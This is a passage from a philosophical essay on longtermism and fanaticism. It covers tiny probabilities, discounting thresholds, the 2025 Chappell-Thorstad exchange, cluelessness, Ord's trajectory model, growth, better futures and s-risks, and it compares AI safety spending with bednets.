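Beckstead and Thomas (2020) use another story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* to show that rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of only 99.9%. You accept, and he offers another swap on the same terms, with ten times as many years and a probability 0.1% lower than before. Each swap multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99.

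| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰·⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Every swap looks like an improvement, yet someone who accepts them all gives up a certain year of life and dies almost at once. There are three ways to respond. One can accept fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, and prefer the last ticket to the first. One can be timid, and hold that at some point no increase in the prize makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. Or one can deny that "better than" is transitive, and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Nobody can then say which ticket is best, and Beckstead and Thomas set this response aside.

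Timidity may seem reasonable when the prize is a longer life, since an extremely long life might become boring. It is less reasonable when the prize is saving lives, because the billionth person saved has as much to lose as the first. Timid people can reply that when the prize is already enormous, even a slight fall in its probability is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A first change makes a win save 10,000 lives, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. A second raises the usual prize to 100,000 and lowers the rare one to 998. Each change risks one life for a much larger gain. After a thousand changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who accepts every change must accept that a large enough prize outweighs the fall from 10% to 9.9%.

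*In defence of fanaticism*, by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, argues that fanaticism is the better choice because rejecting it has these and other drawbacks. Those who reject it must turn down attractive trade-offs like the devil's. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide their rankings. Those rankings may depend on remote events that nobody can now affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. They may also decline to rank two gambles even though they know how they would rank them if they learned more.

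The Egyptian case follows from a common form of timidity, which puts a ceiling on total value. If the past contained enough happiness, the world is already close to the ceiling, so saving a billion people from poverty adds almost nothing. Someone who held this view would need to know how much happiness the past contained before deciding whether to help them.

Fanaticism also has serious problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a coin is flipped until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with each flip, so there is a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. By that measure, the gamble is better than every prize it could give, yet a person who gave up a very large amount of value for it would almost certainly get back less. Beckstead and Thomas prove, without relying on expected value theory,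 that any fanatical theory ranks some gamble above all of its possible outcomes, provided that a gamble is at least as good as another if it can never turn out worse.

A fanatic also ranks any chance of an infinite good above every finite one, which makes it hard to apply this reasoning only to existential safety. Bentham's Bulldog says that the expected value of reducing existential risk is clearly infinite, because humanity might find a way to create infinitely many happy minds. But a bednet might save the person who discovers how to do this, so its expected value would be infinite too. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that for mundane choices, such as cake or ice cream, the chances of an infinite good may be equal and cancel out. There is no reason to expect the chances to be exactly equal for safety and bednets, so a fanatic would have to guess which is more likely to lead to infinite value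 and choose that one, regardless of the number of malaria deaths.

### Limits on value, probability and risk

A ceiling on value, or on the utility that represents it, rules out fanaticism directly. It would also shrink the largest longtermist figures. If utility levelled off at the equivalent of 10¹⁴ lives, a future of 10²⁴ lives would be hardly better, and the case for safety would return to the restricted estimate. Near the ceiling, however, this view gives strange results even at ordinary odds. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a coin. The first pays 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second pays 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and two hours of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the first bet is better, because the additional hour of misery outweighs all the additional happy years. A ceiling can also still favour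 policies that are very unlikely to help. In a world whose history seems to have been a utopia, it could favour a policy that would help a few people, and only if the historians have been lying, because only then would the world still have much room to improve.

Ignoring very small probabilities is a more direct response to the mugger. The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, and its advocates have chosen very different thresholds. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, cites about 1 in 100,000 for the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million for Émile Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton. A threshold can also go wrong when small risks repeat, because someone who ignores a 1 in 10 million risk of death each day runs a total risk of about 0.3% over eighty years.

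The simple rule of ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below a threshold depends on how we describe the outcomes. With a threshold of one in a billion, a guaranteed year of life counts in full. If we describe the same year as a trillion slightly different lives, each with a probability of one in a trillion, we have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas revise the rule to ignore only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes, up to a fixed total probability at each end, except to break ties. The description then no longer matters, but the cut-off is still arbitrary. Suppose one policy would improve 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold, and another would improve a single life with a probability just above it. Under the revised rule, the first policy doesn't rank above the second, however close the two probabilities are.

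Some forms of risk aversion don't rule out fanaticism. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory replaces each probability with a weight that reflects a person's attitude to risk. A cautious person might square the probability, so that a 1 in 100,000 chance gets a weight of 1 in 10 billion. Because that weight is still positive, a large enough prize can still outweigh a certain good. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the billion dollars for AI safety would be worth 10,000 lives on this weighting, compared with about 240,000 from bednets. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, it would be worth 10¹⁴ lives, far more than bednets would save.

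That calculation applies caution to the difference a donor makes. A donor who is cautious about how the world turns out gets a different answer. Suppose the chance of a vast future is 80% and spending raises it by 1 in 100,000. If risk aversion is represented by squaring the probabilities, the increase is worth 1.6 times as much as it would be without risk aversion. So if extinction is the worst thing that could happen, a cautious altruist has more reason to prevent it than a risk-neutral one.

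But extinction may not be the worst outcome. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, argues that a risk-averse utilitarian might have reason to hasten extinction, because survival allows a future full of suffering. If survival leads either to a very good future or to an equally bad one, expected value favours survival when the good future has a better than even chance. For a risk-averse person who squares that chance before weighing it, it must exceed about 71%. Risk aversion strong enough to favour bednets over safety can therefore also favour hastening extinction, which most opponents of longtermism would find much worse than neglecting bednets. It can avoid this implication only if it applies to one's own contribution, but then two donors with identical aims could each refuse a gamble that they would want the pair of them to take.

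Being unsure which of these views is correct may not help people avoid fanaticism either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people weigh moral theories as they would weigh outcomes under expected utility theory, any credence in a fanatical theory makes them fanatical overall. Bentham's Bulldog uses this argument to conclude that people who are unsure about fanaticism should mostly act as if it were true. The argument partly begs the question, because someone who refuses to let tiny probabilities decide between outcomes can also refuse to let a small credence decide between theories.

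In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) thinks that a general rejection of fanaticism is untenable, but that people who find fanaticism counterintuitive can keep some of that intuition by having incomplete preferences, ranking neither the sure good nor the tiny chance above the other. A donor may then choose either the long shot or bednets. The position is attractive because it permits the gamble without requiring it. It would make strong longtermism optional wherever the case for it depends on tiny probabilities.

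### How small are the chances?

Greaves and MacAskill doubt that the case depends on very small probabilities, at least for society as a whole. People wear helmets and seat belts although cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries only about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody considers this fanatical. They estimate that spending a billion dollars has at least ten times that chance of averting an AI catastrophe. The difference is larger still when compared with wearing a helmet, which removes only part of the risk of cycling.

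One donor has a much smaller chance of averting the catastrophe. A gift of $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of a billion dollars, so if its effect is proportional, its chance is one in ten billion. Spending it on bednets would save two or three lives. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, spending it on AI safety would save 10,000 lives in expectation, but would almost certainly save nobody. Greaves and MacAskill compare this to wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, the closest everyday parallel they find. That prevents death about one time in a billion, and they admit that people may wear seat belts for other reasons.

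They trust the judgement about society more than the judgement about the donor, because psychologists have found that people handle very small probabilities badly. Another reason to do so is that individual gifts combine. If 100,000 people each give $10,000, together they buy the 1 in 100,000 chance. If a threshold lets each of them ignore the much smaller chance their own gift provides, none of them has reason to contribute to a project they all have reason to want. Voting and protest raise the same difficulty. When a donor's gift adds to a large common effort, the relevant chance is arguably the group's.

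The philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism. Whether she is right depends on which probability one compares with the threshold for discounting. The 1 in 100,000 figure is the chance of averting a catastrophe, and does not account for how long or large the future would then be. If the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives comes from a 0.1% chance of a billion years, the chance that the money secures those years is 1 in 100 million. If the main estimate of 10²⁴ comes from a one in a trillion credence that biological humans will fill the Milky Way, the chance that the money secures that future is 1 in 10¹⁷.

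| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| $1 billion averts an AI catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 |
| Condorcet's threshold | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Borel's threshold | 1 in a million |
| $1 billion secures a billion years, at a 0.1% credence | 1 in 100 million |
| $10,000 averts an AI catastrophe | 1 in 10 billion |
| Monton's threshold | 1 in 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| $1 billion secures a full Milky Way, at a one in a trillion credence | 1 in 10¹⁷ |

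Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with cycling therefore supports social spending on existential safety if an ordinary long future on Earth is reasonably likely. It doesn't support the largest estimates when they rest on remote scenarios, whose probabilities fall below even Monton's very permissive threshold. A reader who gives 10% credence to space settlement can accept the large estimates without fanaticism, so the dispute depends on how much credence such futures deserve.

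### The exchange of 2025

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (October 2025), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objected that critics of longtermism tend to pick the model of the future they find most plausible and calculate from it alone. But if a model that deserves 99% credence implies low stakes and another that deserves 1% implies enormous stakes, the second model determines the expected value. In the earlier example of an aligned AI, a 3% credence in a lasting fall in risk likewise raised the value of a 10% cut from a tenth of a century to about 500 centuries.

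Thorstad had called the time of perils hypothesis, under which risk falls in this way, "probably false" and the arguments for it inconclusive. Chappell replied that neither claim is enough, because a critic must show that the hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely, unless an opposite scenario with equally high stakes cancels it out. He accepts that some claims, such as a mugger's, deserve negligible credence, but he finds a safe long future far more credible than those.

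Bentham's Bulldog applied similar reasoning to Thorstad's corrections in the same year. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10% chance that humanity would otherwise survive until it was achieved. Together these divide the value of safety by 100. A 1% chance that future people will try to fill space with happy minds divides it by another 100. He thinks reductions of this size hardly matter when set against Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² possible lives. Even if that estimate has only a 0.01% chance of being right, cutting extinction risk by 1 in 10²⁰ would add 10²⁸ lives in expectation.

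The two arguments rely on very different probabilities. Chappell uses 1%, a probability that people act on all the time. In Bentham's Bulldog's last example, the cut has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of saving a population of 10⁵², a probability about 500 million times smaller than Monton's threshold. Someone could therefore accept Chappell's point about models and still reject that example as fanaticism.

Thorstad answered both of them on 26 December 2025. He had argued that the longtermist claims were implausible to begin with and lacked evidence, and in his view the replies simply assigned them convenient probabilities. High-stakes scenarios are easy to invent, such as one in which everyone in the future must listen to Christmas carols forever, which he gives a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He thinks it is sensible to respond by arguing that such a scenario is implausible, and that inventing a good scenario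 to balance it would achieve nothing. Incompatible scenarios cannot all be likely, so most detailed claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities. The time of perils hypothesis combines several such claims, including a fall in risk of four or five orders of magnitude that lasts a million years or more. Thorstad says it is not obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

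He adds that longtermists lower the expected value each time they appeal to a small credence, and that they do so repeatedly, to answer doubts about falling risk, then about population, then about fanaticism and competing moral duties. How many times they can do this before bednets become the better choice depends on the size of the future. At 10¹⁴ expected lives, the AI spending does about 4,000 times as much good per dollar as bednets. One further doubt that leaves a 1% credence reduces that ratio to 40, and a second makes bednets better. At 10²⁴ lives, the AI spending is still better after six such doubts, but not after a seventh. The combined probability may also fall below a threshold that each probability would pass separately.

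In the comments on Thorstad's post, Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said his exception for opposite scenarios already covered the carols, which he found far less credible than the time of perils. He had been explaining how expected value works, he said, and had used the 1% as an illustration for readers who roughly shared his expectations. The paper he was criticising had called the time of perils hypothesis probably false but had not argued that its probability was negligible.

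Chappell is right that a hypothesis can be probably false and still dominate an expected value, and Thorstad's reply doesn't contest this. Thorstad is also right that the probability needs evidence, because a scenario isn't 1% likely just because it is conceivable. The remaining question is how likely a lasting fall in risk is. Thorstad's example of endless carols does little to settle it, because future people will presumably want to avoid catastrophe and work to do so, whereas nobody has any reason to aim at endless carols. A low-risk future could also come about in many ways, so it is a much broader hypothesis than his example. His objection is stronger against Bentham's Bulldog's suggestion that some unknown technology might create 2 to the power of a quadrillion minds, because the only support for that suggestion is that it might be possible.

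A pessimistic scenario can cancel the case for safety only if preventing extinction does enormous harm in it, for instance by preserving a cruel and permanent tyranny. If risk merely stays high forever, safety work still does modest good, and this possibility subtracts nothing from the value the work would have in a safer world. The scenarios of enormous harm are more credible than the carols, so a longtermist has to argue that good futures are more likely than such bad ones.

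A reader of Chappell's post objected that expecting a very long future requires thinking extinction extremely unlikely in some later century, given survival until then, which looks as overconfident as dismissing the time of perils. The reader withdrew the objection after calculating that the expected length of the future is infinite even if risk falls only in inverse proportion to the number of centuries survived. But this conceded too much. Suppose the risk is one in six this century, one in seven in the next, one in eight in the one after, and so on. The expected length is then infinite, but the first billion years contribute only about 72 centuries to it. For the future to have astronomical value, risk must fall faster or the value of each century must rise greatly.

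### When effects fade or point both ways

Even if the future is vast, the effects of a present act may not last into it. Tarsney calls this the epistemic challenge to longtermism. Suppose that spending raises by *p* the chance that civilisation survives the near future, and that each year an event wipes out the difference with probability *r*. The event could be a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation the spending saved, or the rise of another civilisation that would have replaced humanity if humanity had died out. If each year of civilisation is worth *v*, the expected benefit is roughly *p* × *v*/*r*, which may be small even when the future could last for billions of years.

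Space settlement changes the result. In Tarsney's second model, settlers leave after a thousand years and civilisation fills a growing sphere, so its value rises with the cube of time. The benefit from settlement varies roughly with 1/*r*⁴, where *r* is the rate of later disruption, so halving *r* makes the benefit about sixteen times as large. A million dollars spent on safety can therefore do more good in the model than the same sum spent on global health, even though Tarsney assumes that it raises the chance of survival by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound for the increase from the same spending is half a million times higher.

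When *r* is uncertain, its low values dominate the expected value, as low rates did for discounting. A 0.1% credence that the rate is a tenth of one's best guess adds about ten times as much value from settlement as the best guess does. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the world it relies on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. The fading of effects therefore does not refute the case by itself, but makes it rely more on reasoning that opponents of fanaticism reject.

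Tarsney's model assumes that we know which acts help. Greaves questioned this in a 2016 paper, *Cluelessness*. Almost any act changes who meets whom and which children are born, and so has enormous unforeseeable effects. Often this doesn't matter, because we have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones and can treat them as cancelling. In harder cases, which she calls complex cluelessness, we have reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Technology for deflecting asteroids, for example, could protect the Earth or help someone attack it.

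Some philosophers think that a person in this position should not have a single probability for each outcome. They represent her beliefs by a set of probability functions, and one option is better than another only if it does better on every function in the set. If safety beats bednets on some functions and loses on others, neither option is better. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI safety spending saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 on every reasonable function, though they are less sure of this than of the corresponding claim about single probabilities. Their reply addresses only functions on which the spending does too little good, while a sceptic is more likely to worry about functions on which it does harm, perhaps because safety research makes powerful systems easier to build and sell. If the spending raises risk by 1 in 100,000 on some functions and lowers it by the same amount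 on others, its expected effect ranges from a billion lives lost to a billion saved, even on the restricted estimate.

People also dislike gambles whose odds they don't know. Most would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. This preference favors bednets, whose odds of doing good are better known. Greaves and MacAskill consider the preference irrational. They add that an altruist who has it should apply it to the overall state of the world. The chance of extinction is already highly uncertain, they argue, and pandemic preparedness need not make it more so.

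Chappell thinks cluelessness doesn't affect the decision. If we give some credence to views on which we know nothing about the long run, and some to views on which education or the avoidance of nuclear war is likely to do lasting good, then on his view we should act on the second group. This works if being clueless means expecting an effect of exactly zero but, as one commenter pointed out, it fails if the expected effect is a range. Suppose we give half our credence to the range above, from minus a billion lives to plus a billion, and half to a model on which safety spending saves 100 million. The combined range runs from 450 million lives lost to 550 million saved, so we still can't tell which way to act.

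Bednets also affect the long-run future. The children they save will have descendants, and a larger population could speed up both research and the arrival of dangerous technology. GiveWell can estimate how many deaths the nets prevent this decade, but nobody can estimate their effect on the next million years. A donor who chooses bednets because their benefits are certain is leaving those later effects out of the comparison. The donor needs a reason for doing so that does not also excuse ignoring the harm a present policy might do to future generations.

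## Does the same reasoning favour other large future goods?

Bednets, schools and constitutions can all affect the long-run future, and multiplying even a tiny effect by 10¹⁴ lives gives a large number. Many other goods could therefore compete with existential safety, including economic growth, better values, larger populations and the prevention of suffering. To do so, an action must have an effect that is large relative to the whole future, that lasts (*Past and future trajectory changes* calls such effects "sticky"), and that would not have happened anyway.

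That last requirement rules out many of the most useful acts in history. Beckstead (2013) gives the example of the light bulb in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. If Thomas Edison had not invented it, someone else would have done so later. His invention therefore gave the world some extra years of electric light, which is a large benefit by ordinary standards but a tiny one on a scale of a million years.

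### The future as a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord compares long-run effects by drawing the future as a curve. The horizontal axis shows time, and the height shows how much value the world produces per year at that time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, which is *a* × *T* if the average height is *a* and the future lasts *T* years. An action that changes the future produces a new curve, and the action's value is the area between the two curves.

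This method assumes that every piece of value has a date and that total value is the sum of the amounts at each date. This holds on the total view, but not on a view on which value depends on the average welfare of everyone who ever lives.

Ord describes four simple ways to change the curve. One is an advancement, which shifts the curve to the left by bringing all later progress forward by *d* years. Humanity skips the next *d* years at today's level of value, *v*₀. If the future ends on a fixed date, humanity also gains *d* years at the final level, *v*ₑ. Everything in between happens as before, only sooner, so the advancement is worth (*v*ₑ − *v*₀) × *d*. But if the end also comes *d* years sooner, humanity gains no years at the final level and loses *v*₀ × *d*.

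A speed-up compresses the curve, for example by fitting every 101 years of progress into 100. A gain lifts the curve by the same amount at every date, and an enhancement lifts it by the same percentage. Ord compares all of these with a better chance of surviving the near term, which multiplies the expected value of the whole future. Raising that chance from 80% to 81% multiplies that value by 81/80.

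The table applies these ideas to an invented future. One year of the present world is worth 1 unit. Value climbs steadily to 100 units a year over the next ten thousand years and stays there until the future ends, a billion years from now. The total is about 10¹¹ units.

| Change | Units added |
|---|---|
| One-year advancement, end date fixed | 99 |
| One-year advancement, end comes forward too | −1 |
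| 1% speed-up, end date fixed | 4,900 |
| 1% speed-up, end comes forward too | −990 million |
| Gain equal to 1% of today's value | 10 million |
| 1% enhancement | 1 billion |
| Future 1% longer, at the final level | 1 billion |
| Chance of survival one percentage point higher | 1 billion |

Every row but the last takes near-term survival for granted, so someone who thinks survival only 80% likely should multiply those figures by 0.8.

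The advancement adds about one part in a billion. If the future lasted twice as long, the advancement would still add 99 units, but the gain, the enhancement and the extra chance of survival would each be worth twice as much. Bostrom's ten-million-year ratio is based on the same comparison.

Some gains depend on how long the future lasts but not on how good it becomes. Saving a species is an example, if the species has value for as long as it exists. Suppose its existence each year is worth a millionth of what the world now produces in a year. Saving it would then be worth 1,000 years of current world output if it survived for a billion years, but only one year of output if it died out after a million years, as a typical species does.

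### Growth and technology

The economist Tyler Cowen, who also argued against pure time preference, holds that sustained economic growth should take priority, within limits set by individual rights. Because growth compounds, a century at 2% a year leaves people about 2.7 times as rich as a century at 1%. If the welfare of later generations counts in full, a policy that raises the growth rate even slightly seems to do more good than most forms of charity.

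Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI safety, accepts this reasoning in *On progress and prosperity* (2014) for the next hundred years and perhaps the next five hundred. He denies that it extends to the whole future, because growth must stop long before history ends. At 2% a year, the economy would be 10⁸⁶ times its present size in ten thousand years, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Once growth levels off, people live at the same standard whether the economy grew quickly or slowly before then. Christiano argues that if the world of 1800 had magically become the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, and then the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

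Growth can look much more important than this if we assume that value will keep rising exponentially. If value rose by 2% a year until the end, a one-year advancement would make every later year 2% better and so add 2% to the value of the whole future. Ord doubts that exponential growth could last that long. Under cubic growth, which he thinks physical limits might suggest instead, a one-year advancement would add only four parts in a billion to the value of a billion-year future. After two centuries of exponential growth, people may be mistaking a brief phase of history for the long-run pattern.

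A permanent speed-up would be more valuable than an advancement if value kept rising, but it is hard to find one that nobody else would have brought about. Farming sped up history enormously, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever invented it first caused an advancement rather than a permanent speed-up. Ord thinks the phonetic alphabet is a better candidate because it arose only once.

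Even the small benefit of an advancement depends on how history ends. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), written for the research organisation Forethought, Ord distinguishes endings that come at a set time however fast we progress, such as the death of the sun or an asteroid strike, from endings that come at a certain stage of development, such as a war fought with weapons that nobody has invented yet. If the end depends on development, faster progress also brings it forward, so people reach the best times sooner but history contains fewer good years. Historians can show that progress has made lives longer and richer, but not whether it has also brought the end closer. Ord does not conclude that progress is bad, but he thinks its defenders have left a gap in their argument, which most economic models hide by assuming that progress continues for ever.

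Defenders can point to dangers whose timing does not depend on technological progress. Large asteroids will strike and supervolcanoes will erupt eventually, and a more advanced civilisation has a better chance of surviving them. At Ord's earlier estimate of natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century, reaching complete protection a year sooner would raise humanity's chance of survival by about one in a million. For a billion-year future, that is a thousand times as valuable as the advancement itself. However, man-made dangers are larger, and faster technological progress hastens their arrival almost as much as it improves our ability to deal with them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation is more favourable, with a ten-year jump raising the chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points. That benefit would far exceed the others, but it too comes from survival and not from higher living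 standards.

Growth therefore matters to the very long run mainly as an expensive way of reducing existential risk. Ord suggests that advancing all progress by a year might take about as much effort as everyone alive makes in a year. Suppose, generously, that $1 billion could advance progress by one day. In a million-year future with a long plateau, this would add about three parts in a billion to the future's value. Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound for AI safety spending is that the same sum would cut risk by 1 in 100,000, which is worth about 3,700 times as much.

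Christiano considers the mix of progress, such as whether vaccines come before engineered pathogens, about ten times as important as its pace. But if faster progress as a whole would be harmful and some kinds would help, anyone who defends progress in this way has to accept that the remaining kinds are worse than average. Ord thinks these might include much of science, technology and economic growth.

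Someone who accepts the high, lasting risk in Thorstad's constant-risk model has less reason to dismiss Cowen's priority on growth than someone who expects humanity to last a billion years. If existential risk stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to last about five centuries. One year is then about 1/500 of the expected future, and growth might never level off in that time.

### Better values and institutions

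Beckstead's other examples are stronger than the light bulb. The men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have written a different one, and it still shapes policy partly because it is so hard to amend. Some moral ideas that spread with Christianity could also have been different and still have influence. These are trajectory changes, meaning lasting changes in how good the future is. Beckstead counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme case of a trajectory change.

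Such changes easily meet the requirement that they would not have happened anyway, but it is much less clear that they last. The political struggles of Egypt's Old Kingdom ended over four thousand years ago, and it is hard to name anything they changed about life today. Four thousand years is less than half a per cent of a million years. People in the future will presumably repair bad institutions when they notice them, just as they will make the discoveries we fail to make.

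But people who inherit bad values may see nothing to repair, as Beckstead points out, and some conventions become too hard to replace even when everybody knows of a better one. The English keyboard layout is a trivial example. Suppose the first constitution of a civilisation that spans many star systems gives some people an unfair share of resources and requires a nine-tenths majority to amend it. If the favoured group makes up more than a tenth of the voters, it could block reform for ever. The case for trajectory changes depends on whether some values or institutions will become permanent in this way, and on whether people alive now can influence them before that happens.

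MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) argues that improving the future humanity will have if it survives deserves about as much priority as preventing catastrophe. A supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of two numbers, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the value of the best future it could feasibly achieve.

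In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which he says are close to his own views. The expected future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Raising Surviving by one percentage point increases this to 8.1%, while raising Flourishing by one point increases it to 8.8%, a gain eight times as large. Certain survival would add 2% of the best feasible value, while perfect flourishing would add 72%, or 36 times as much.

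These ratios compare the size of two problems, and they are little help in judging where a dollar does more good. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 11% makes the future a tenth better, whereas raising Surviving from 80% to 81% makes survival only 1.25% more likely, a ratio of 8. That ratio depends on our estimate of the best feasible future. If that future turned out to be ten times as good as we thought, the one we now expect would reach only 1% of it, and the ratio would rise to 80. No project would have become more effective, because each percentage point of Flourishing would stand for ten times as much improvement. MacAskill also gives a case with Surviving at 99% and Flourishing at 1%, where the larger problem is 9,801 times the size of the smaller, but such a figure depends at least as much on how good we imagine the best future to be as on our opportunities.

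Comparing costs requires an estimate of what money can achieve. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, $1 billion for AI safety raises Surviving by 0.001 percentage points. To match it, $1 billion spent on values and institutions would have to raise Flourishing by 0.000125 points, making the future better by one part in 80,000. That improvement is small, but it would have to last as long as the future does. The evidence for the AI figure is weak, and there is no comparable figure for Flourishing. MacAskill regards this doubt about what can be achieved as the strongest objection to his view, and it is why he places the two kinds of work in the same range instead of ranking Flourishing first.

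He has two further arguments in its favour. The first is that people already want to avoid catastrophes that would kill them and their families, but few work on how good the world will be in a million years, so the easiest improvements may still be available. The second is that a world that only just avoids extinction is likely to be badly coordinated. If, as a result, the worlds that safety work saves reach 5% of the best feasible value instead of 10%, each percentage point of survival probability is worth half as much, and the ratio of 8 becomes 16. This second argument is weaker for dangers such as asteroids, because facing one is not evidence of how well a society governs itself.

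Much depends on whether a surviving civilisation would correct its own mistakes. In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best possible course. If they do, Flourishing is already high and survival is most of what matters. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that this does not make an excellent future unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim at them. Engineers succeed partly because they agree on what counts as flying and find out quickly when they have failed, but people trying to create the best possible world have neither advantage.

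Part of the dispute is about what "existential catastrophe" means. Bostrom replied to Beckstead that getting permanently stuck in a radically inferior state already counts as one. Ord would apply the term to futures worth up to about a tenth of what they could have been, so a future that stayed forever at MacAskill's 10% would be on the borderline. MacAskill's figure is an average, which could combine a few excellent futures with many poor ones, and preventing the poor ones could count as reducing existential risk on Ord's definition. Preventing extinction and preventing a disappointing future still call for different work, such as stockpiling vaccines for the first and making rules against any group seizing permanent power for the second.

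MacAskill gives several examples of work that might improve the future if humanity survives. Governments could prevent a small group from using advanced AI to take power, agree on how to divide resources in space, and decide what rights digital minds should have. Developers could give advanced AI good values as well as making it obedient. These proposals are more promising than general efforts to improve society because they concern decisions that might be hard to reverse. A school reform whose effects fade within a century lacks this advantage, even if it does a lot of good in the meantime.

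### Larger populations

On the total view, having 1% more happy people at every date makes a civilisation 1% better. Ord calls this kind of change an enhancement. Someone persuaded by the numbers in the argument for safety might therefore try to raise the birth rate. Whether the increase would last depends on what limits the population later. If people eventually fill whatever space they have, extra births now only help them fill it sooner. If the population is growing at 1% a year, adding 1% more people now is a one-year advancement, worth about one part in a billion of a billion-year future.

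The result is different if fertility stays below replacement, because 1% more people today would then mean 1% more in every later generation. On the estimate of thirty billion remaining births, that is 300 million more lives. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add the same number in expectation, but enlarging the present generation by 1% would require about eighty million additional births. A permanent return to replacement fertility would do far more, mainly because it would stop humanity from slowly dying out.

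Faster space settlement offers a larger gain. If settlers spread outwards 1% faster, they occupy about 3% more volume for as long as they keep expanding. But later generations will choose their own ships, so a present decision makes a lasting difference only if it somehow fixes their speed. The case for faster settlement also depends more on the total view than the case for better values does. For someone who judges the world by average welfare, a larger population with the same quality of life is no improvement. Beckstead observes that an astronomical loss could come from a lower quality of life instead of a smaller population, and people who reject the total view can still care about that kind of loss.

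### When the future might be bad

If a vast future makes small improvements valuable, it also makes the prevention of vast suffering valuable. Longtermists call the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale an s-risk. MacAskill includes these risks under Flourishing and says they might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and on what can be done about them.

His model shows how much they could matter. Suppose the expected 10% for Flourishing includes a 1% chance of a future as bad as the best feasible one is good. Replacing that possibility with an empty future would raise Flourishing by one percentage point, which is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by eight points. A project that did this would pass the test if the suffering would otherwise be permanent, for instance because a tyranny had made itself impossible to overthrow, or because a society had created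 huge numbers of suffering minds and recognised no duty to them.

The same possibility threatens the case for survival itself. In Ord's formula, a higher chance of survival multiplies the average value of the future, so if that average is negative, safety makes things worse. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) rightly lists the sign of the value of humanity's continued existence as an open research question. If good futures reach only 10% of the best feasible value, a fairly small chance of a terrible future is enough to cancel them. If a terrible future is as bad as the best one is good, the expected value falls to zero when the probability of a terrible future is one in eleven. For someone who thinks the worst suffering counts ten times as heavily, the threshold is about one in a hundred.

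This is a problem for anyone who uses a low estimate of Flourishing to argue that survival is the smaller problem, because the lower the estimate, the less certain it is that survival is good at all. One reason to expect terrible futures to be rare is that people generally try to avoid suffering and seldom aim to cause it, so such a future would usually require indifference or cruelty combined with enormous power. History has enough examples of both that the probability is hard to dismiss, especially if the victims are beings whose suffering the powerful disregard. Ord notes that his curve would need adjusting to include the welfare of animals, which could make the value negative even for the present.

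A negative estimate of the future's value would not mean that anyone should hasten extinction. Killing everyone alive would violate the rights of eight billion people, and MacAskill stresses that good outcomes are only one part of morality. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a surviving civilisation might realise that it is heading for a terrible future and change course. It would do so only if the people in control cared, and in the worst futures they probably would not. Doubt about whether the future will be good on balance still favours work that makes a surviving world less cruel over work that only makes survival more likely, because the first is valuable even if the future is bad.

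### Does the argument prove too much?

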